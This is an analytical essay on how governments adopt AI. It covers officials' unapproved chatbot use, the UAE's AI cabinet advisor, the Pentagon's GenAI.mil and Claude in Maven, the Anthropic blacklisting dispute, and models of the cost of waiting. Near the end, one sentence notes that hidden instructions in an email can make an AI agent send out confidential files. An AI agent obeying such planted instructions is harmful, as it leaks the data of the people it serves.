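KPMG surveyed 349 people in July and August 2025, mainly leaders and senior professionals in federal, provincial and municipal government. Some were KPMG clients, so the sample does not represent the whole public service, but senior staff are closer to important decisions than most. Of the 48 percent who used AI for work, half relied on publicly available tools and another 17 percent combined these with tools from their employer. About 32 percent of all respondents therefore used public tools at least some of the time, while only 22 percent said their organisation had implemented AI. Employers may have approved some of these public tools, so the share who used AI without permission could be well below a third.

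Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Among enthusiastic AI users in workplaces that provide little access to approved tools, 64 percent used personal logins and 70 percent used AI for work tasks without their manager knowing. These figures do not represent public servants in general.

The same survey suggests that most public servants who want to use AI do so whether or not their employer provides it. Among those who use AI in their private lives, 33 percent in poorly equipped workplaces never use it at work, compared with 28 percent in the United States, which scores well on access to tools. This small difference is only a rough measure of how many people a lack of official tools holds back. It compares a group of workplaces across ten countries with the whole of one country, so it could have other causes.

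Approved tools can make officials' use of AI safer without reducing how much AI advice they receive. Among US public servants who use AI at work, 89 percent say they have access to tools through their organisation. An analyst who switches from her private account to an official one may get much the same answers, with better protection for the data she enters.

All three surveys were paid for by companies that sell AI products or consulting, which benefit if governments decide they need more official tools. The surveys could also understate shadow AI, because some employees who hide it from their managers will also hide it from pollsters.

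### AI that comes with other software

Officials can also receive AI without looking for it. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal buildings, bought software to track the maintenance of its facilities and equipment, and the product included a customer support chatbot. GSA officials told GAO that the supplier had offered the chatbot as an added capability and that they had not defined a requirement for one. The Department of Veterans Affairs also acquired AI as part of a medical software product, which it ordered through an existing GSA catalogue.

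A supplier avoids most of the barriers by adding AI to software that an agency already uses, because the agency has already signed the contract, approved the product's security and connected it to the data. GAO notes that agencies can get new capabilities faster when suppliers introduce them. But without contract terms written for AI, agencies face a greater risk of unexpected costs and of model drift, in which a system becomes less reliable over time.

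Suppliers are adding AI to the software officials use to read and write, such as email and word processors. Suppose an update adds a three-line AI summary to the top of every paper that goes to a minister. On a busy day she may read only the summary. The AI would then influence which arguments she sees, perhaps without her realising it, even if she had never opened a chatbot.

This kind of use is also harder for an agency to notice. Butler cites an analysis by the software company Zylo that found ordinary network monitoring can miss shadow AI because it often runs inside approved platforms. GAO's report doesn't show how common the practice is, since GAO chose its 13 acquisitions for variety. Suppliers cannot add AI this way to a program that an agency wrote itself decades ago and still maintains alone.

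### Leaders who consult AI themselves

In March 2025, New Scientist revealed ChatGPT queries by Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, which it had obtained under freedom of information law. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT gave him a ten-point list of obstacles (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*). The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* reports that he also asked which podcasts he should appear on and what "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant.

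Kyle's question about small businesses concerned policy in his own area, but the reported exchange does not show what he did with the list. Even if a later policy had addressed the same obstacles, that would be weak evidence that the list influenced it, because his civil servants would probably have named many of those obstacles too.

Kyle's department at first refused New Scientist's request, saying the records would include personal conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025). In February 2025 the department declined to release his full ChatGPT history, according to DSIT's *Response* (2025). After the queries came out, lawyers in Ireland warned that Irish freedom of information law could also cover officials' use of chatbots. In April the Scottish Government (2025) said, when asked, that it had not sent officials and ministers any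 guidance on ChatGPT since the story.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in an interview published on 3 August 2025 that he often used AI for a second opinion. Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes two of the questions he had in mind: what others had done, and whether "we" should "think the complete opposite". A politician who asks AI for the opposite view may be testing his own judgment rather than deferring to it.

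Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesperson answered that the prime minister did not use sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. That answer addresses the security risk but not the critics' complaint about influence. Kristersson was still in office 13 months later, when he spoke to his British counterpart, as the UK Government's *PM call with Prime Minister Kristersson of Sweden* (2026) records.

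The United Arab Emirates has gone much further by making AI advice part of official procedure. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, analysing their decisions in real time and giving technical advice.

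*UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, published by the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, later described the system as deployed on all federal boards from January 2026. This one newsletter report does not establish how the boards used the system or whether they followed its advice. In April 2026 the government added AI to the name of the council that reviews draft policies and laws for the cabinet.

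The UAE cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor on 2 September 2026. *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that 32 specialised AI advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each subject that comes before the cabinet. The cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions with AI support, so that it can decide quickly and without interruption. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the Advisor will connect new topics to past cabinet decisions and give a final recommendation on each one.

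Two weeks later Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which governs the largest emirate, first used a similar platform in a meeting. The AI analysed proposals, wrote summaries and offered insights during the discussion, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). It also linked its output to the original documents, which would help members check it. At the meeting, the council's chairman approved an expansion of public nurseries from about 3,000 places to 12,000 by 2029. The article does not say whether the AI recommended the expansion, or whether he would have approved a different number without it.

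Emirati officials clearly intend AI to have influence. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, who chairs the renamed council, wants the government to use it "to shape policies and decisions" (WAM, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase*, 2026). The experts in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) say the Advisor will not replace ministers' judgment. AI could shape decisions without replacing that judgment, at least at first. But a minister who receives a finished recommendation on every subject will need less effort to accept each one than to decide whether to disagree.

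The UAE went from announcing an AI member of the cabinet to launching the Advisor in about 15 months, less time than the slowest US agencies need to award a contract. The UAE is a poor model for most governments because it is small and wealthy and has powerful rulers, but it shows that official AI advice can reach the highest level of government quickly if the officials there want it.

### Is informal use too shallow to matter?

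Even so, informal use may not affect policy. In KPMG's survey, public servants used AI mainly to summarise information, draft and edit documents, do preliminary research and generate ideas. An official who uses a chatbot to improve her prose has not handed over her judgment, and Kyle's question about podcasts was not an important government matter.

These tasks differ in how close they come to the decision. Editing usually changes only the wording of a recommendation that someone has already made. A summary affects which facts an official knows, and a list of ideas affects which options she considers. The influence of AI advice also depends on how much officials trust it. Butler cites research by the security company UpGuard in which about a quarter of employees counted AI tools among their most trusted sources of information, on a par with their managers. Those employees work in many industries,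 so officials may be warier.

Small effects can also add up. Suppose a ministry writes 5,000 policy papers a year, its staff consult AI on 30 percent of them, and the AI changes the recommendation in only 2 percent of those. AI would then change 30 recommendations a year, and nobody would know which ones. If most staff used the same model, the changes might also lean in the same direction, whereas the mistakes of many separate advisers would partly cancel out.

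The accounts of Kyle, Kristersson and the two Emirati councils document the use of AI, but they do not identify a decision that would have been different without it. Several kinds of evidence could establish that AI changed a decision.

- **An experiment.** Researchers could give similar officials the same policy problem, with an assistant that favours one option for some, an assistant that favours another for others, and no AI for the rest. If the recommendations followed the assistants, AI would be shaping the advice.
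- **Opinions recorded in advance.** Officials could write down their preferred option before they consult AI, and researchers could count how often it changes and whether the new option came from the chatbot.
- **Gradual access.** A ministry that gave a tool to randomly chosen teams first could compare their recommendations with those of the teams still waiting.

An invented source in a published policy paper would be weaker evidence. It would strongly suggest that the paper contained AI text nobody had checked, but the minister might have made up her mind before anyone wrote the paper.

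To find out how much officials relied on AI for past decisions, researchers would need the chat records. An agency can keep these records for a tool it provides, but it may not know that an analyst has a private account. A government that is slow to provide official tools therefore makes it harder to measure how much its officials already rely on AI.

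## What forces governments to adopt technology they have resisted?

An official can consult a chatbot without anyone's permission, but a government officially adopts AI only when someone with authority decides to. Many agencies have delayed such decisions for years with few consequences for themselves.

Delay usually hurts a private firm sooner than a government agency. If a bank takes a week to approve a loan and its rival takes an hour, the bank loses borrowers, then profits, and may eventually be taken over. Taxpayers can't send their returns to a faster tax office, and the one they have will open next year however badly it performs. Failure may even bring an agency more money, as it did with Canada's Phoenix payroll system.

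Results in government are also hard to measure. A bank can count its bad loans, but an education ministry may wait ten years to learn whether a reform worked, and its officials may then disagree about the reasons. Competition therefore reaches an agency mostly through people outside it, such as a minister who might lose an election, a legislature short of money or a general who might lose a war. If none of them passes the pressure on, the agency doesn't have to change.

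### Comparison with the neighbours

Voters can put pressure on a government by comparing it with a neighbouring one, which economists call yardstick competition. Suppose a state takes nine weeks to process unemployment claims during a recession. Its voters cannot easily tell whether the claims office is badly run or just overwhelmed. If a neighbouring state has had the same recession and pays in five weeks, they have reason to ask the governor to explain the difference.

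The comparison works best when the same outside events affect both states. It misleads voters if a large factory has closed on only one side of the border. For the comparison to work, voters also have to hear about the difference and blame the governor for it.

Even then, voters are comparing waiting times, and the governor could shorten the queue by hiring clerks. Yardstick competition leads to AI only where AI looks like the cheapest way to catch up. It should also affect services much more than advice, because people notice when a payment is late, but hardly any voter could say whether the neighbouring finance ministry got better advice on debt.

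In the English council elections, voters seemed to punish poor ratings more than they rewarded good ones. If voters judged AI-assisted services the same way, a government would have reason to avoid falling visibly behind but little reason to go first. Neighbouring governments could then all delay adopting AI for years, until a few adopted it and made the others look bad.

### Military rivalry

Armies come closer to competing the way firms do, because a state can lose a war. But wars are rare, so in most years generals react to what they believe a rival is doing. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". This is the forced-deference argument's point about rivals, but he applied it to developing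 AI rather than following its advice.

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, in December 2025, three years after ChatGPT became public. The platform grew very fast.

| Date | Reported users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | Users at launch |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | "Daily users" in one report, simply users in another |
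| End of August 2026 | 1.7 million | Everyone who had used it since launch |
| September 2026 | More than 2 million | Users in one week |
| September 2026 | About 500,000 | "Power users" |

*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives the June figure and describes it as daily use. That is hard to believe if, as MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* reports, only 1.7 million people had ever used the platform by the end of August. The Pentagon also has a reason to report large numbers, since its AI strategy calls on it to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". The count of power users in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) is probably a better guide to how many people have changed the way they work. That is about one in six of the department's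 three million personnel.

Even by the lowest of the 2026 figures, the change was rapid for an organisation used to five-year development programmes, and it followed orders from the top. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The strategy set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI down, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth said that obstacles in data sharing, security approval, testing and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

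The board can waive rules, but that doesn't prove it has. The versions of ChatGPT and Grok added to GenAI.mil in August 2026 were accredited to handle sensitive unclassified information, so the Pentagon did not skip security approval for them.

A chatbot platform is also one of the easier things for an army to adopt. It costs little compared with a new aircraft, and no unit has to disband or retrain for a different kind of war. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed US official complains that GenAI.mil has no API and cannot work inside an email inbox. The official pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and claims to do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. Military rivalry had led the department to give nearly everyone in it access to a chatbot in under a year, but the chatbot was not yet connected to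 much of their work.

### War and other emergencies

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces were already using Claude through the Maven Smart System. Palantir operates Maven, which is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used it to gather satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. This account comes from the BBC's sources, cited in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

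The war made the Pentagon depend more on AI it already had. Earlier emergencies also made agencies more dependent on technology they already had, as with Microsoft's free security upgrade and the repair of HealthCare.gov.

In an emergency, an agency rarely has time to replace a system it depends on. If benefit claims rose tenfold in a month, as they might in a pandemic, an agency with a 45-year-old payment system could not install a new one before claimants needed their money. It could add a chatbot to answer claimants' questions, relax some checks or borrow staff. So an emergency may lead an agency to add AI quickly alongside an old system and keep that system for another decade. AI advice is easy to add in this way, especially if officials were already using the tool informally.

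### Budget and staff cuts

An agency that loses staff still has to process the same number of claims, so it should be more willing to automate. The US has provided a rough test of this since early 2025, when the Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce and promoting AI at the same time.

Federal AI inventories do not show an obvious jump in the number of uses when the cuts began. Growth rates from Brookings imply that agencies added roughly 1,400 uses in 2024, the year before the cuts, which tripled the total to about 2,130. They added roughly 1,500 more in 2025, an increase of 69 percent.

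The comparison is rough because the reporting instructions changed in both years and the inventories leave out any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency used itself. A large effect of the cuts might also take more than a year to appear. But staff cuts can make an agency less able to automate even as they increase its need for automation. Agencies lost some of their technologists in these cuts, which may also have made other staff warier of AI.

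Agencies have already neglected some of the required safeguards, or at least failed to document them. Of the high-impact systems in use in 2025, more than 85 percent lacked some required information about risk management, such as testing before use, monitoring and ways to appeal. An agency may have tested a system without recording it in the inventory, and the gaps may have causes other than the cuts.

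By December 2025 the administration was hiring technologists again, through the US Tech Force. The programme plans cohorts of 1,000 people who spend one or two years in government, and more than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an America First Policy Institute brief that argues for faster adoption. Staff on such short terms may help an agency install a system but leave before the system's advice gets worse and the agency needs someone to find out why.

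### Workload

Citizens can use AI to write to the government as easily as officials can use it to reply. Suppose a planning office receives 1,000 objections a month and can just about answer them all. If AI makes objecting easier and the number rises by a fifth, the office falls behind by 200 a month. After a year its backlog is 2,400 objections, almost two and a half months' work.

The office could hire a fifth more staff, make it harder to object or let software sort and summarise the letters. In a year of budget cuts, the software is probably the easiest to get approved. This can happen without any minister caring about AI or any rival government adopting it first. The law may still require an official to consider each objection, but she might do so by reading an AI summary.

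Congress creates a comparable burden for the Pentagon by demanding regular reports. By June 2026 officials were boasting that they used AI to generate some of them, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Its headline quotes the instruction "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Officials had started using AI for this task within six months of GenAI.mil's launch.

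Staff can use AI to draft a report without deferring to it, as long as someone who knows the subject checks the draft. But members of Congress ask for these reports so they can supervise the Pentagon. If the staff responsible only skim the text, Congress will be relying on an account that no one at the Pentagon has thought through.

### The order to stop using Claude

Political leaders can also force an agency to give up technology it has adopted. Anthropic had supplied AI to the US government since 2024, and its Claude was the first advanced model cleared for the Pentagon's classified systems. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating over Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to all uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges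 To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth, also on social media, announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate what they sell, and gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch to other models.

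Removing Claude took the Pentagon longer than planned. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September another senior official, Emil Michael, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and all the Maven work had moved months earlier. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, more than five weeks after its deadline. The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use the week before, including in operations against Iran. Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if the last uses were outside Maven.

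Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such models are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove. The more closely a department builds AI into its work, the harder it is for even a determined leader to withdraw it.

Two courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the government had given the company no notice or chance to respond, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under another law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends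 "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer that criticises the ruling, the appeals court excused the lack of earlier notice partly because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. An emergency can therefore make it easier for a government to skip procedures when it drops a technology, as well as when it adopts one.

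The reversal may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has overturned several rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The administration was not united on the ban. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm it in early September after comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

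The Pentagon decided to give up Claude at the start of a war, even though people familiar with its work called the tool critical, because its leaders refused to let a supplier restrict how they used it. This is only limited evidence that governments can resist competitive pressure to adopt AI, because the Pentagon kept Claude for seven months while it brought in models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael also claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT. If the Pentagon had stopped using AI altogether in wartime, the evidence would be much stronger. The Pentagon also wanted fewer limits on AI than Anthropic did, so the dispute did nothing to preserve human control over weapons.

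### Which barriers give way

Pressure seems to work fastest when the leader who feels it also controls the rules that block adoption. Hegseth could order the use of AI and waive departmental requirements in the same month. A manager in a benefits office may face just as much pressure from her backlog, but she has to ask other people for money, a contract and security approval.

Even Hegseth's board cannot waive the law that makes the Pentagon classify its spending as research, procurement or maintenance, a system known as the "color of money". Software companies do all three at once, improving a product while customers use it. The America First Policy Institute says that AI purchases have stalled for months or failed completely because they seemed to need three kinds of money. Since 2019 a pilot scheme has let the Pentagon pay for some software from a single budget, but only in small amounts.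 The institute wants Congress to extend the scheme to AI purchases, so this barrier may be removed too.

Orders also cannot make up for missing computing capacity or security guidance. The institute reports a shortage of secure computing capacity for classified work. It also says that some agencies have delayed or abandoned AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because they lack clear security guidance. Agencies have held back despite strong encouragement from the White House, and they have good reason to, because an attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary email and make an agent send out confidential files.

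The type of technology matters as much as the strength of the pressure. Decades of pressure from auditors have done little to speed up the replacement of old systems, but the Pentagon added GenAI.mil without replacing any. Pressure is therefore most likely to work where AI can run alongside existing systems, as it can when it advises officials.

### Pressure to use AI and pressure to follow it

None of these cases documents an official who had to follow AI advice against her own judgment because a rival would otherwise have won. The closest example is a rule described to Vincent by an unnamed official who uses AI for almost everything and has told staff not to bring in any work they have not run through AI at least once. The rule was partly meant to make them learn a new skill.

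This pressure to consult AI comes from a manager rather than an enemy or a voter. Staff can obey the rule by asking the chatbot for comments and ignoring them all. But the rule may still discourage disagreement, because an analyst who rejects the AI's correction may have to defend her choice to a boss who trusts the tool, whereas accepting it requires no explanation.

Claude's use in the war with Iran involved much graver decisions. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that, according to sources cited by the Washington Post, Maven was using Claude to help choose and rank targets in real time. Officials also often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. Kahn told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot and had no connection to systems that could fire a weapon, so a person still had to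 act on what it produced.

An officer who approves a target recommended by the system may have studied it carefully or approved it in seconds. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how long officers spent on each recommendation, how often they rejected one, and what happened to those who did. A commander who lost his post for overruling the system would be evidence of forced deference, as would a minister who stopped questioning a forecast because lenders charged more whenever she departed from it.

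## Does waiting help if AI keeps improving?

An agency can put off adopting AI for years unless a war or an order from the top forces it to act. By the time it adopts AI, the technology will probably be more capable, and the agency's rivals may have learned to use it well. The agency may or may not have learned which systems to trust.

### The adoption curve in numbers

Griliches described the spread of hybrid corn by when it started, how steeply it climbed and where it levelled off. The logistic curve puts similar features into one formula:

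A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − m)))

Here A(t) is the share of a ministry's decisions that AI influences in year t, and K is the ceiling that share approaches. The midpoint m is the year in which the share reaches half of K, and the rate r sets how steeply the curve climbs. The notation exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Long before the midpoint, this exponential term is very large, so A(t) is close to zero. At the midpoint the term equals one, which makes A(t) half of K. Later it shrinks towards zero and A(t) approaches K.

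For hybrid corn, the rate was about 1 where farmers switched quickly and about 0.5 where they took twice as long.

Suppose that without inertia the imaginary finance ministry would have a ceiling of 80 percent, a rate of 1 and a midpoint in 2030. The table compares this case with three kinds of slowness.

| Share of decisions that AI influences | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 | 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
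| No inertia (K = 80%, r = 1, m = 2030) | 10% | 40% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Later start (m = 2036) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 40% | 80% |
| Slower climb (r = 0.5, m = 2032) | 10% | 22% | 40% | 70% | 79% |
| Lower ceiling (K = 40%) | 5% | 20% | 35% | 40% | 40% |

The slower ministry has a later midpoint as well as a lower rate. If it differed only in rate, it would be ahead of the others before 2030, because a flatter curve must start earlier to reach the same midpoint.

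If the ministry makes 1,000 decisions a year, the six-year delay keeps AI out of a total of about 4,800 decisions. The lower ceiling eventually keeps AI out of 400 a year. By 2042 both have kept AI out of the same number of decisions. After that, only the lower ceiling adds to its total, by 400 decisions a year.

The ceiling in the formula is fixed, but if better advice raised it from 80 to 95 percent during the delay, the late ministry would climb to 95 percent. The climb can also be fast after a late start, as the rapid growth of the Pentagon's chatbot platform shows.

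### Countries that adopted late

Country-level data provide some evidence on whether late adopters catch up. Comin and Mestieri studied 25 major technologies of the last two centuries in 139 countries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017). They separated how late a technology arrived from how intensively a country used it afterwards. On a logarithmic graph, a later arrival shifts a country's curve sideways and less intensive use shifts it down. These shifts correspond roughly to m and K, although the curves are not logistic and have no fixed ceiling.

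On average, a technology took 42 years to reach a country, and non-Western countries used it about half as intensively as Western ones. Over the two centuries, the difference in arrival times between rich and poor countries narrowed, but the difference in intensity of use grew and is larger for recent technologies than for old ones.

If governments followed the same pattern, they would start using AI soon after firms but use it less for a long time. Gallup's survey looks a little like this, since public employees are about as likely as private ones to use AI at all but less likely to use it often. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes government use of AI will stay low.

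The comparison has limits, though. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity diverged. Their model uses taxes to represent obstacles such as interest groups that restrict a technology, or a lack of credit or roads for cars. None of these obstacles is a decision to leave some choices to people, and a government could remove most of them if it had the money.

Low use also cost countries income. The average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in the spread of technology account for about three-quarters of that increase. A country can survive a century of low use, but a governing party that falls behind its rivals may lose the next election. Persistent low use among countries is therefore weak evidence of how long a government under pressure could keep its own use low.

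### A fixed lag and a growing gap

In Comin and Mestieri's model, a country's lag is the difference in age between the newest version of a technology in use there and the newest version that exists. By this measure, a ministry using a two-year-old AI model has a two-year lag. Vaintrob points out that if AI progress is faster than linear, a fixed lag produces a growing gap in capability.

If a capability doubles every *d* months, a model released *L* months after the ministry's is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). The usual estimates of *d* come from the length of tasks AI can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months for the whole period since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*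 (2026) gives roughly four months for recent progress.

With a lag of 24 months, the best model can do tasks about 11 times as long as the ministry's model can if the doubling time is seven months, and 64 times as long if it is four. With the four-month doubling time, if the best model can do eight-hour tasks, the ministry's two-year-old model can do tasks of seven and a half minutes. A year later, the best model can do 64-hour tasks and the ministry's can do one-hour tasks. The ratio is still 64, but the gap has grown from just under eight hours to 63 hours.

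These factors depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's table also gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would make the factor nearly 300. METR later reduced some recent measurements by up to 20 percent, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. This makes the recent trend, which matters most for this calculation, the least certain.

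Task length does not measure the quality of policy advice. A model that can work on a programming problem for 64 hours is not 64 times better at advising on pensions than one that can work for an hour. Programmers can often test whether code works, but a government cannot repeat a pension reform under different advice to see which was better. Even the most capable model will also fail to predict some recessions when it forecasts revenue.

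Whether the gap in advice grows depends on how usefulness rises with capability, which nobody has measured for policy advice. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a government with a 24-month lag is always six doublings behind. The gap would stay constant if each doubling improved advice by the same amount, shrink if each helped less than the one before, and grow if each helped more.

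The same progress can look much smaller on a different scale. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would more than quadruple over the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Over the same period, Epoch AI's index of benchmark results rose from 150 to 161. Neither figure measures how much more a minister should trust the newer model.

The calculation is more useful for showing how much change a late adopter has to adjust to. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, staff who change models once a year get a system that can do tasks eight times as long as the previous one could. Staff who wait two years get one that can do tasks 64 times as long, without having practiced on any of the models in between. If officials learn to check AI by seeing where it fails, the larger jump is harder to manage.

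Still, people who practice early with weak models may learn the wrong lessons. An analyst who learned in 2024 to look for invented references could miss a subtler mistake by a model that cites real ones. Brookings also warns that a pilot started today may be obsolete before an agency can extend it to all its staff. An agency that waits avoids some wasted pilots.

### When waiting is worth its cost

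A ministry that can easily drop a system loses little by trying it now. Waiting matters more when the choice is hard to undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing wild land, which nobody can fully restore afterwards. If better information is coming, keeping the choice open is valuable even to someone who does not mind risk. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to firms. A firm that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait for better information, and should count the value of that chance as part of the factory's cost.

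Suppose the ministry could never remove an AI system once it adopted it. The system has a 60 percent chance of turning out well, which would be worth 100 to the public, and a 40 percent chance of turning out badly, which would be worth −80. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80, or 28.

Waiting a year loses 15 in benefits. If the ministry learns during that year whether the system is good, it adopts the system only if it is, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 15, or 45. If it learns nothing and adopts the system anyway, the delay gains it nothing, and waiting is worth 13.

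| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Adopt now | 28 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 45 |
| Wait and run a test that is right four times in five | 26.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing and adopt anyway | 13 |
| Adopt now, with a way to remove a bad system and cut the loss to 20 | 52 |

If waiting would teach the ministry either everything about the system or nothing, it beats adopting now only when the chance of learning everything is above 47 percent. If waiting instead provides a test that is right four times in five, the ministry has a 48 percent chance of adopting a good system and an 8 percent chance of adopting a bad one. That is worth 41.6 before subtracting the loss from delay and 26.6 after, slightly less than adopting at once.

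In this example, being able to remove the system is worth more than a year of perfect learning. Real systems usually fall between permanent and easy to remove. The Pentagon stopped using Claude, but it took seven months and a direct order.

Better AI can make waiting worthwhile even if the ministry learns nothing. If another year of progress raised the chance of a good result from 60 to 80 percent, waiting would be worth 49, again after subtracting the 15. This would not justify waiting forever. Once the chance was 80 percent, adopting at once would be worth 64, while waiting another year to reach 85 percent would be worth 58.

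Competition can change the answer by increasing the loss from delay. When the loss from a year's delay exceeds 32, the ministry does better to adopt now, even if waiting would have taught it the whole truth. A government whose rivals are gaining quickly may therefore be right to stop waiting, even though it has learned nothing new.

The calculation includes results for the public but not whether officials still exercise judgment. Officials could stop questioning a forecasting system that turns out to work very well. To preserve human judgment, the ministry needs to know whether the system works on average, where it fails, and who will notice when it does.

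### How dangerous is it to fall behind?

Vaintrob expects the gap in AI adoption between the US government and private companies to widen. Companies that use AI well earn money and gain experience that help them use the next system. Government agencies may also have particular trouble with AI agents. She says the gap might not grow if AI progress stalls, adoption becomes a top national priority, or the government takes more direct control of AI development.

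She worries more about loss of control than about inefficiency. Regulators may not understand what AI companies are doing, and groups with AI-assisted lobbying may gain influence over a government that cannot keep up. Without anyone planning it, power could also shift within the government to the bodies that use AI to take on more work.

That last possibility is a serious problem for the hope that slow adoption protects judgment. Suppose the finance ministry needs three weeks to estimate the cost of a proposal, while the prime minister's office gets an estimate from AI in an afternoon. Ministers will start asking the prime minister's office instead. The finance ministry's economists would keep their independent judgment, but fewer decisions would depend on it.

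In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give reasons to be less alarmed. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish progress in AI models from the much slower work of building useful products and reorganising institutions around them. Firms have to do that work too, so if a bank takes ten years to reorganise, a ministry that gets the same model two years after the bank has not lost much.

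This view is about adoption, so faster progress on benchmarks does not refute it. Narayanan's early estimate that few work hours involved generative AI supported it. The growth in daily use since then challenges it more, particularly in finance. But employees can use chatbots daily at a bank that has not changed how it approves loans.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect slow change in payments and casework, but less reason to expect it in policy advice, where adopting AI needs no reorganisation and the worry about deference to AI is greatest.

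Vaintrob also warns that slow adoption now leads to rushed adoption later. Some readers of her essay objected that she gave no evidence that gradual adoption is safer. They have a point, since her argument rests on reasoning about time, staff and bargaining power. HealthCare.gov and the hurried first contracts for Maven offer some support, but neither compares a gradual adopter with a late one, and HealthCare.gov was not an AI system.

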